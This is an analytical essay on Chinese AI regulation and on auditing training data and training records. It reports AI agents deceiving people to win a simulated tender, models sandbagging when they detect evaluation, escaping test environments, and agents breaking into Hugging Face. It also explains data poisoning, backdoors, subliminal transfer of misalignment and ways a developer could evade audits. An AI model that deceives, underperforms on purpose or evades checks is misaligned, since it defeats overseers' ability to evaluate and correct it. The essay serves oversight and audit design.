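Filing was slower in 2023, when, according to Sheehan, companies held back releases for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first approvals, which were "essentially licenses at the time". He says the process has since become more like registration. It still takes many hours of staff time, mostly on political and social content.

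### Legal powers and actual practice

The CAC's legal powers go well beyond reading a report and trying a chatbot. Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets the responsible departments inspect generative AI services and requires providers to cooperate. On request, a provider must explain the source, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithms work. It must also give "necessary" technical and data support. Much of this is pipeline access, which CAISI does not clearly have.

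The article does not mention weights, checkpoints or training logs. An official could argue that "necessary" support includes them, and a Chinese company would gain little by contesting this in public. But a duty to explain the training data is weaker than a duty to hand it over, because the official still depends on the company's account.

As far as the public record shows, reviewers receive much less than Article 19 might give them. Sheehan says developers have not had to submit their weights, "at least historically". He describes reviewers as having black-box access and the developer's own report. The CAC may have demanded more from particular firms without announcing it.

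The missing weights matter less in China than they would in the United States because most leading Chinese developers publish theirs, so the CAC can download them without using any legal power. It still needs the company's cooperation to see the data and the training code, which usually stay private even when the weights are public (ChinaTalk, 2026).

### What falls outside filing

Filing applies to services for the public. According to Sabio, internal research and development and systems that only employees use generally fall outside the procedure. Serious accidents have already happened at this internal stage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity testing. A Chinese company could have the same kind of accident with a model it did not yet have to file.

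The government would probably hear about such an accident afterwards. Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules from 2025 require organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but do not require anyone to tell the public. Colville also gives an example of how companies can come to disclose less. The Chinese developer Z.ai had published a ledger of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, but the ledger later disappeared from its website. Z.ai now says on the site that future findings will go through state vulnerability databases.

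Published weights are harder to classify. TC260 defines a provider as someone who offers a service, for example through an interactive or programmable interface. A downloadable file of weights is neither kind of interface, so on a literal reading a laboratory that only publishes a model with a research paper provides no service. Most large developers also run a chatbot or an API in China, which must be filed, so officials will usually see some version of the same model. But the filing covers only that service, not the copies that other people download and alter or any service that the firm offers only abroad.

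A company would still be unwise to surprise the government with a very powerful model. In a summary of the July interview, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes the view that releasing a frontier model without a heads-up would be "very bold and self-destructive behavior". Such political pressure can influence companies where the written rule doesn't apply. But outsiders can't measure it, and officials learn from it that a release is coming, not what the model can do.

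Even for a filed service, the required tests omit most risks unrelated to content. Some of these risks have appeared in Chinese models. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a review of more than 200 documents that found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 describing deception, self-replication or attempts to get around limits. In one simulated tender, agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities to win the contract, and kept up the deception when told to try again. A model that lied in this way could still pass every content test in the filing standard. Most of the cases came from controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures, and Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet.

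### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials know about these risks. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September under the CAC's guidance, lists among its model risks models that gain permissions or resources without authorisation, actively deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It also describes reported cases in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or covered up what they had done. In other cases, models broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations.

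Filing relies mainly on evaluations. If a model can recognise a test and change its answers, a high score on the developer's questions and a good impression from the officials' accounts may both mislead. TC260 also writes that outsiders find it difficult to audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, because the vendor designs them alone and the rules are not transparent. With open models, users can strip the safeguards out, and the developer can't repair every copy. The framework also lists poor explainability as a risk, since it makes faults hard to trace and correct.

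But the framework does not bind anyone by itself. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a broadcast interview that it is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick to judge a company (printed by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A firm that ignores it breaks no law, though it may have more difficulty with the CAC.

The framework could become binding indirectly. The committee that wrote it also wrote the filing standard, and could use that standard to turn "hides its real abilities" from a listed concern into a test that developers must run and report. It is not obvious what the test would be, because it would have to catch a model that underperforms on purpose and is trying to defeat the test.

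Rules for AI agents are closer to having legal force. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy in May 2026 that identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI says would be the first in the world. China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. It has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

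### The industry ministry's benchmark and what firms publish

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology added its own safety benchmark in July 2026. The benchmark improves on self-assessments, in which each company assembles its own questions, because officials can compare different companies' models on the same tests. It affects a release only if another rule, such as the filing standard, requires a particular score for launch.

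CAICT, a research institute under the ministry, also runs safety assessments. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the first round of 2026. Companies could register their models, the tests were to take place in June and July, and CAICT would then issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests fall into five categories and include the safety of models that write code, so they come closer to covering cyber risk than the 31 filing risks do. An outside body runs the tests and the public sees some of the results, but companies enter by invitation, so one that expects a poor result can stay away.

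Chinese companies publish few safety results for their models. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published a count of 857 model releases by nine Chinese firms. Only 31 of these, or 3.6%, had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The firms averaged 95 releases each, so the total probably includes many minor variants that might not need a separate safety report. A count limited to flagship models would be more informative.

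SemiAnalysis also cautions that firms may have run tests without publishing them. The filing procedure makes this very likely, since every filed service should have an assessment report with the CAC. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all said they test their systems regularly. The count is therefore weak evidence of how much firms test, though it is good evidence of how little the public can check. It also doesn't show whether the unpublished tests covered anything beyond content.

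### The draft export controls of October 2026

Export officials may soon need facts about models that the CAC has not had to ask for. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed 40 additions to China's catalogue of controlled technologies and gave the public a month to comment. ChinaTalk reports that 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need an export licence. Large AI models are in the licence group. The controls would cover a model's weights, key checkpoints, source code and architecture, as well as techniques for training it or running it faster.

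The draft covers any model that reaches at least one of three thresholds: two trillion parameters, 10²⁶ training operations, or a "global leading" level, defined in the draft as ranking in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk used data from the research group Epoch AI to identify which Chinese models would reach either of the first two thresholds.

| Threshold | Chinese models over it in October 2026 | What officials would need to check it |
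|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion parameters | Four: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | The weights |
| 10²⁶ training operations | None; the largest are at about 2 × 10²⁵ | Training records and a rule on what to count |
| Global top ten | Depends on the ranking | A choice of ranking |

The parameter count is easy to check. A file of weights consists of arrays with known dimensions, and adding up their sizes gives the total. The file's size is also a fair check, since two trillion parameters take up two terabytes at eight bits per parameter and one terabyte at four. Anybody can do this for a model with published weights. API access would not reveal the count, so for a closed model officials would need the file itself, plus some assurance that it holds the model the company plans to export.

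A company can also design around the parameter limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, which might perform just as well. ChinaTalk still considers parameters the better measure of the Chinese frontier, because many Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which keeps the operation count low. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, or 80% of the parameter limit, but its pre-training took about 10²⁵ operations by the usual rule of thumb, or 10% of the 10²⁶-operation limit. To reach 10²⁶, DeepSeek would have had to train the same model on about 340 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion.

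Training operations are much harder to verify, because the finished weights carry no reliable record of them. An official can apply the same rule of thumb, but the company supplies the number of tokens. Officials could make a second estimate from the hardware. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. An inventory of chips could show whether a company had that much computing power available, but not which model it was training. The total also depends on whether officials count failed runs, reinforcement learning and the specialist models that a firm merges into the final one. The largest Chinese runs are at about a fifth of the limit, so a rough estimate is enough until a company comes close to it.

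The top-ten test needs no inspection, but it leaves the most to officials' judgement. The draft allows rankings by overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety performance or training efficiency, among other measures, and does not name a body to do the ranking. V4-Pro falls below both numerical limits, so only the top-ten test could cover it.

The announcement also created an interim system, effective immediately, under which firms must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the revised catalogue takes effect. This includes selling or licensing the technology abroad and passing control of it to a foreign owner. Whether publishing weights counts as an export is uncertain. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which, according to ChinaTalk, may refer to open releases. The controls would not apply to technology that is already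 public, so companies had a reason to publish large models before the rule became final.

If the ministry adopted the draft and applied it to open releases, the government would gain legal control over model weights, which filing does not clearly give it. ChinaTalk, however, classes the rules on frontier models as mainly meant to protect intellectual property. A licensing official would want to know what technology is leaving the country and who will receive it, and could learn both without testing whether the model is dangerous.

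### Does China already have a working release gate?

Some observers think China is better prepared than the United States for a dangerous model. Compliance Week's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) states this view in its title, which refers to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed Washington in 2026. A co-founder of Zhipu has predicted a Chinese equivalent before the end of the year, and the American think tank IAPS expects one in February 2027.

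Sheehan argues for the gate by comparing it with the United States, where he says the Trump administration struggled from April to July to decide which agency was in charge. A Chinese company, he says, already knows that its test results go to the CAC before release. He expects the CAC to begin by adding cyber tests to the existing ones. For a model with the full abilities of Mythos, he expects a staged release, in which government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure get access first to repair their systems, then selected companies, then everyone else. Kevin Xu, of the publication Interconnected, also expects the government to delay the release of such a model until banks and operators of public infrastructure have fixed their systems' weaknesses.

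Some evidence suggests that the CAC can act on more than political content. In July, as part of a clean-up campaign aimed at AI applications, it made the developer MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code.

The case against the gate starts from the same interview, in which Sheehan says that the required tests do not cover cyber capabilities, that most of the effort goes into content, and that developers have not had to submit weights. A chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects would therefore pass even if it could break into a power company. The staged release is also a prediction, and ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of partly fictional scenarios from the same month, treats it as only one of three plausible outcomes. In another, a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model as usual, and specialists discover what it can do a few days later.

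The two views are compatible because officials can have the authority to stop a release without knowing when to use it. China has that authority, and adding cyber tests would fairly quickly give officials some of the knowledge they need. API access is enough for such tests if officials have skilled testers and a version of the model that doesn't refuse their requests. But a model that hides its abilities from evaluators, as TC260 warns some do, could pass the new tests too. Officials would probably need evidence from inside the model or from its training to detect this, and the filing process Sheehan describes doesn't collect any.

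An error in China's review would also be hard to correct. The CAC can order a chatbot offline after launch, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Most of the leading Chinese models have downloadable weights, so the review has to catch problems before release.

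## Inspecting the training data

China sets numerical thresholds for inspecting training data. An assessor picks at least 4,000 items at random and reads them, and at least 96% must be free of listed content risks such as subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. Software then checks at least 10% of all the data, and 98% of that sample must pass. TC260 introduced these thresholds in its 2024 filing standard, and two national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 retain them. One is the final version of the filing standard. The other, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers only data.

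The two texts differ slightly on sampling. TC260 wants a separate sample for each type of data (text, images, audio and video). The State Administration has the assessor draw the sample from all the training data, and applies the same method to fine-tuning data. Neither text defines an item, so an item could be a one-line comment or a whole book.

In China, a provider must test a sample from each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The provider repeats the test on the data it collects, then filters all of it with keywords, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) or human spot checks. The State Administration also requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type. If every website counted as a source, no developer could take text from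 more than 100 of them, so the requirement makes sense only for broad sources such as an entire web crawl.

Providers may run these checks in-house. Both standards are recommended, not mandatory, as their GB/T prefix indicates, though TC260 wrote its standard to support filing. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated TC260's text, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are while Chinese firms compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

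No American arrangement has an equivalent rule, and none clearly gives auditors access to the training data. An American auditor who got access would have to choose a sample size and a pass mark. Working out what the Chinese numbers would achieve could help with that choice.

### What a sample of 4,000 can show

The training set for a model like Nemotron 3 Ultra might hold 10 billion documents, since its 20 trillion tokens would come to that many at 2,000 tokens each. Someone who spends a minute on each of 4,000 of them would finish in 67 hours, or less than two weeks of work.

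A sample of 4,000 documents estimates averages well. If 4% of all the documents were bad, about 160 in the sample would fail, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 25. The check would therefore expose a developer that had skipped filtering altogether.

A training set of 10 billion documents that only just passes, with 4% of them faulty, contains 400 million faulty documents. Even an assessor who finds no faults in a random sample of 4,000 can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 7.5 million of the 10 billion are faulty. If a share *p* of all documents is faulty, the chance that *n* random draws include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* = 4,000, this chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 0.075%.

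Whether that bound is good enough depends on how bad documents affect a model. Scattered insults in 0.075% of the pages probably change a model very little, because the rest of the data outweighs them. The bound is much less reassuring if a fixed number of bad documents can do harm regardless of how much good data the model is trained on.

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The models were meant to learn to produce gibberish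 after the trigger and behave normally otherwise, a target chosen here that is harmless and easy to measure.

The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The team found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

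An auditor should not rely on the exact figure of 250. The largest model in the experiment trained on 260 billion tokens, and Nemotron 3 Ultra trained on about 77 times as many. The experiment tested only simple behaviours, and more complex ones might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In Pythia, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a finished product.

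Still, an audit has to allow for a small number of planted documents. If somebody had planted 250 among the 10 billion, different inspections would compare as follows, counting a working year as 2,080 hours.

| Inspection | Documents examined | Planted documents in the sample, on average | Chance of including at least one | Reading time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand sample under the Chinese rule | 4,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 67 hours |
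| Hand sample with a 95% chance of success | 119 million | 3 | 95% | about 950 working years |
| Software sample under the Chinese rule | 1 billion | 25 | almost 100% | none |
| Everything, by hand | 10 billion | 250 | 100% | about 80,000 working years |

A larger hand sample would not solve the problem. The software sample would contain about 25 of the planted documents, but the software would also have to recognise them. Developers build their keyword lists and classifiers to find things like subversion and defamation, not pages of nonsense. Even if the software flagged all 25, the data would still pass, because a 98% pass mark allows 20 million failures in a sample of a billion. A pass mark limits how common a fault is, so it is the wrong test for a fault that does damage even when rare.

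The State Administration's standard advises providers to screen for poisoned data and repair or remove it. It describes an attack close to a backdoor, in which an attacker plants data with special features so that the model gives wrong answers to particular inputs. But the screening is optional in the assessment, so a provider can skip it and still comply. TC260 adds a duty to inspect the model itself regularly for backdoors, which is a different and harder technical problem.

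A sample of the same size, 4,000 items, is much more likely to include poisoned examples when the dataset is small. If an attacker had poisoned 250 of NVIDIA's 135,000 or so safety examples, a random 4,000 would include about seven of them, and the chance of missing them all would be less than one in a thousand. One person could read the whole set in about 13 months, and would probably notice an example in which the model helps with a harmful request. An auditor with few readers should therefore have them read the post-training data first and leave most of the web pages to software.

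### Data that looks harmless

Inspecting training data can reveal a fault only if the fault is visible in the text. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that does not mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything except numbers and separators, and trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student's training data did not include the instruction, yet in one setting where the animal was a wolf, the share of the student's answers that named wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

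An inspector could read all 10,000 lists and find only numbers. A teacher model can also pass its preferences to student models through ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that training students on a teacher's paraphrases raised their preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. A preference for dolphins doesn't matter to an auditor, but Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment, a broader tendency towards harmful behaviour.

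Other researchers have reproduced the effect, though its strength varies a lot. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the central claim but found a much larger effect in Qwen models than in Gemma, and essentially none in Ministral. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the effect appeared in all eight new tasks. When the task was summarising texts, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

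It is less clear whether the effect would occur in full-scale training. Many of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose rank limits how complex it can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. They conclude that the effect is a fragile by-product of these settings. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the effect does not require LoRA. Its experiments used small base models, including ones with 160 million parameters, so neither result settles what happens in a model thousands of times larger.

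Findings also conflict on whether teacher and student must share a base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that they must. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this. After Qwen was trained on number lists from OLMo, a model from another family, it named tigers in 2.6% of its answers, down from 8.4%. The same test in the other direction also showed no transfer. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. In some of those models, the frequency of each number alone carried much of the signal. That might explain the conflicting results, since a model can learn frequencies regardless of its base model.

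### Distillation within and between firms

Subliminal learning matters most for distillation, which NVIDIA and DeepSeek both use to merge their specialist models into the final one. Two developers are too few to show how common the practice is, but they include one from each country, and both use it as a regular stage of production. The effect is best established between models that start from the same base. If the specialists and the final model do, a bad habit that the coding specialist picked up could reach the final model through exercises unrelated to that habit.

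A sample of documents would be little help here, because the student writes the text and the teacher contributes only probabilities, which an inspector reading the text would not see. The experiments described above trained students on finished text, so how easily a trait would pass through probabilities is an open question.

Distillation also crosses the border between the two countries. NVIDIA, for example, trained its reasoning specialist largely on data from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two firms have different base models, and the closest available test of training across different base models is reassuring. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a version of Alibaba's Qwen that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered 11,000 general instructions. A standard Qwen model trained on those answers improved at counting letters by up to 32.5 percentage points. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano did not improve after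 training on Qwen's answers, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.8% before.

The risk is probably higher when a firm builds on another firm's published weights and also trains on that firm's outputs, because the two models may then share a base model. An American company can easily end up in this position because so many Chinese models have public weights. An auditor should therefore ask early which base model a developer started from and which models produced its synthetic data.

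### Provenance records

Content filters can miss a fault in training data that is not visible in the text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that tracking where the data came from, and testing the model that generated it, may still reveal the fault.

The Chinese rules already require much of this record. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, a provider must log the web address, dataset name or contract behind the data it collects, attach source information to each sample, and label training batches so that their contents can be traced. For AI-generated fine-tuning data, it must also record the supplier, version, date and an identifier. The assessor checks at least 1,000 samples from each type of source. The agency's earlier draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), set the minimum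 at 100. Checking whether distillation data conforms to human values is optional.

At 200 bytes each, these records would take up two terabytes for 10 billion documents and fit on a single disk. Reconstructing them after training would cost far more than keeping them, and may be impossible for pages that have since changed, so a government that wants such records has to require them before training begins.

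A web address shows where a page came from but not who edited it before the developer copied it, so the address wouldn't reveal that a Wikipedia article had been poisoned. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

Records of AI-generated data are more useful because they lead the auditor to the teacher. An American auditor examining NVIDIA could follow the log to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, download the published weights and test that model directly. The auditor might even be able to use the weights to predict which traits the teacher is likely to pass on. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that traits transfer better when researchers can also induce them by adding the teacher's internal signal to a running model. But the auditor could not make DeepSeek explain how it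 had trained the teacher. A Chinese official who traced data to a closed American model would have less to work with, perhaps only API access to a later version. In both cases, the auditor would also have to verify separately that the log is true.

### Filtering by software

Software can read all of the training data. A classifier with 100 million parameters, at two operations per parameter per token, would need 4 × 10²¹ operations to read the 20 trillion tokens used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. That is less than 0.1% of the estimated operations used in the model's pre-training. A more capable classifier with seven billion parameters would need about 4%.

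False alarms are the bigger problem. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one document in a thousand. In a dataset of 10 billion documents, it would wrongly flag 10 million. Even if it also caught all 250 planted documents, a reader would have to go through about 40,000 flagged documents for each planted one, and reading them all would take 80 working years. A developer can avoid this by deleting every flagged document before training, since losing 0.1% of the data does little harm, but an auditor who arrives after training can't.

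A filter doesn't have to remove every poisoned document to prevent a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, 100 poisoned documents were not enough to create one, so a filter that removed 150 of the 250 might have prevented it. If an attacker planted 2,500, the filter would have to remove 96%. Souly and colleagues also describe work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who made a model learn responses to particular prompts without including these in the training data. They conclude that developers cannot rely on filtering alone to rule out backdoors.

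*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents STIFLE, a method for countering subliminal signals, and reports that STIFLE identifies and prevents the transfer of hidden traits without harming the student model's performance on its task. The evidence comes from fine-tuning tasks with animal preferences, so it is not yet known whether the method works on a large training run or on a trait nobody planted.

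### Tracing an answer to its source

An auditor can also trace a suspicious answer back to the training examples that caused it. The direct way is to retrain the model without a given document and compare the results, but that takes a full training run for each document. Attribution methods estimate the difference instead. Many calculate how each training example would adjust the weights, then look for examples whose adjustments would make the suspicious answer more likely.

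Doing this for the whole training set takes roughly as much computing as the training itself. Each adjustment also contains as many numbers as the model has parameters, so researchers have to compress it. At eight kilobytes per document, an index of 10 billion documents would fill about 80 terabytes, which is manageable, but an outside auditor would need access to a computing cluster like the developer's. Searching only a suspect part of the data, such as the safety examples, would take far less computing.

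Attribution works best for faults that a few documents cause, such as a false claim that the model keeps repeating. It could also help with a backdoor, but only once the auditor knows the trigger, because without the trigger the model gives no suspicious answer to trace.

Data attribution works less well for subliminal learning. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that it does not reliably filter out the effect. A likely reason is that no small group of examples is responsible. If the signal lies in how often certain numbers occur across thousands of lists, each list contributes almost nothing.

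Nief and colleagues describe a more targeted remedy from Schrodi and colleagues, who identified the tokens at which the teacher and student models make different predictions. Masking those tokens during fine-tuning eliminated the effect. An auditor would need the teacher as well as the data to repeat this, which is a practical reason to require developers to keep a copy of every model they distil from.

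## Checking the record of how the model was trained

A developer's list of data sources shows only what the firm says it used. An auditor can test the list because the same starting weights, data and code should produce nearly the same new weights. The auditor takes a saved checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training as the developer recorded it, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. If the two differ by more than ordinary noise, the record is wrong somewhere.

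### How the check works

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) turned this idea into a procedure. Earlier researchers had used re-running to settle who owns a model, and had assumed that a cheater would spend less on computing than the original training cost. A government can't assume that about a large developer, so Choi and colleagues aimed for a procedure that would work even against a cheater willing to spend any feasible amount.

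The developer hands over a transcript of the run, which contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The auditor also needs the optimiser's state, a set of running averages that affect the size of each adjustment and usually take up more space than the weights. The developer should commit to the whole transcript before the auditor picks segments to check. Otherwise, it could prepare an honest version of only those segments. It can commit without releasing any data by giving the auditor a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.

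A training transcript can be consistent and still false. A firm might claim that its starting weights were random when they were close to the finished model's, or craft training examples that push the weights toward the values it wants. To prevent both, Choi and colleagues have the developer hash the full dataset before training and use the hash to seed a public random-number generator, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later swaps one document, the seed changes, and the new data order no longer matches the checkpoints. The developer has to set this up before training because an auditor can't add it afterwards.

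Re-running every segment would cost as much as the original training, so Choi and colleagues add a cheaper test that covers all of them. Just after training on a passage, a model predicts it slightly better than similar text it has not seen, and this advantage then fades. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the score is:

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average prediction error on held-out text − prediction error on *d*

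On average, the score should be highest at the checkpoint saved right after the segment that contains *d*. If a segment's documents show no such peak, the developer probably didn't train on them at that point. The auditor only has to run the model, not train it, and can sample 1% of the documents in each segment. Choi and colleagues report that their new tests take 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

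Researchers tested the procedure on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens and simulated several ways to cheat.

| What the developer does | Test that exposes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joins two runs and hides the early data of the second | Size of the change in the weights; memory of earlier data | Both show a clear break |
| Invents checkpoints by averaging real ones | Memorisation test | Caught with 1% of the data |
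| Trains on extra, undeclared data | Re-running the segment | Caught with 5% of added computer code or 50% of added web text |
| Skips data it claims to have used | Memorisation test | Distinguishes even 5% of skipped data from none |
| Adds a few documents, or slightly edits the weights | None | Missed |

The memorisation test can't expose undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to try. Re-running a segment of training can expose it, but only if the auditor picks the right segment. The 250 planted documents that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment would fall under the last row.

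The chance of picking a falsified segment depends on how many segments the developer falsified. NVIDIA's run for Nemotron 3 Ultra had about 800 checkpoints, so re-running 1% of the segments means re-running eight. If half of all segments contained undeclared data, eight random picks would include at least one of them 99.6% of the time. The chance would fall to 57% if a tenth of the segments contained undeclared data, and to 1% if only one did.

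The auditor can improve these odds by checking how far the weights moved in each segment, since a large addition in one segment causes a spike. But legitimate runs have irregularities too. NVIDIA's two restarts and its averaged base model would all look like breaks in the record, and an auditor would have to check each one against the engineers' notes.

### Why honest runs do not match exactly

A computer rounds each result to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the answer. Suppose it keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

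In a large cluster, thousands of chips each calculate part of an adjustment to the model's weights. The order in which the cluster adds up the parts can vary with timing, which can change how the total is rounded. The next step then starts from slightly different weights, and the differences build up over thousands of steps. A mixture-of-experts model can magnify them, because a tiny change may send a token to a different expert. The rounding may also differ if the auditor uses a different type or number of chips.

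The auditor therefore has to accept a match within some tolerance. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the re-run weights and the reported weights, then divide it by the average distance the two runs moved from their common starting point. An error of 0.02 means the end points differ by 2% of that average distance. To set the tolerance, the auditor can repeat an honestly reported segment of training several times and measure how far apart the final weights are.

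The limit must be loose enough to avoid false accusations, but loosening it gives the developer more room to hide something. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a small edit to the weights could insert a backdoor without detection. Their experiments used only four chips. The noise could be larger on a frontier cluster, so an auditor would have to measure it there before accusing anyone.

Researchers have since tried to remove the noise. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in 2024 that a developer can calculate in higher precision than it needs, round the results, and log the rounding decisions that could have gone either way. An auditor who follows the log on a different type of chip gets identical weights, so the auditor doesn't need to allow any tolerance. They demonstrated this on GPT-2 and an image model, both tiny compared with frontier models. Higher precision also slows training, and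 developers have commercial reasons to use lower precision, as NVIDIA did with its output layer.

A cryptographic proof would avoid re-running any of the training. Choi and colleagues judged such methods impractically slow in 2023. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AAL-3, which requires this kind of evidence, was not yet achievable.

### The cost of re-running 1%

Re-running 1% of a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 50 times the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training, would take 5 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, so the re-run would take about 3.5 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $7 million. A cluster of 10,000 chips would finish in about two weeks.

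| Training run | Operations | H100 hours to re-run 1% | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, pre-training | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 46,000 | $92,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pre-training | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 67,000 | $135,000 |
| Hypothetical frontier run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 million | $7 million |

These figures cover only chips, not storage or staff, and hold only if H100s can reproduce the developer's arithmetic. If the auditor's cluster reached only 20% utilisation and rent were $4 per GPU-hour, the largest re-run would cost $28 million. Running each segment three times to measure the noise would triple the cost. The memorisation tests, at 1.3% of training compute, would add about $9 million.

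Even the base figure of $7 million would use up most or all of a year's budget for an AAL-3 audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimate at several million dollars. But it is 1% of the $700 million that the whole run would cost at the same prices, and a government could afford it for a few models a year. Getting the right machines may be harder. Google trains on chips it designs itself, so an outside auditor would probably have to rent them from Google. To get around this, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer re-run the chosen segment and save checkpoints at shorter intervals, until each piece is small enough for the auditor to repeat.

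### Why post-training is harder to check

Re-running works best for pre-training, because the developer fixes the data in advance, but much of AI's recent progress has come from later stages. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict held-out text. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, an issue of his AI newsletter, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI used little held-out text and the models don't all split text into tokens the same way. But if he is right, an auditor who confirmed every step of GPT-5.2's pre-training would learn little about why it outperformed GPT-4.

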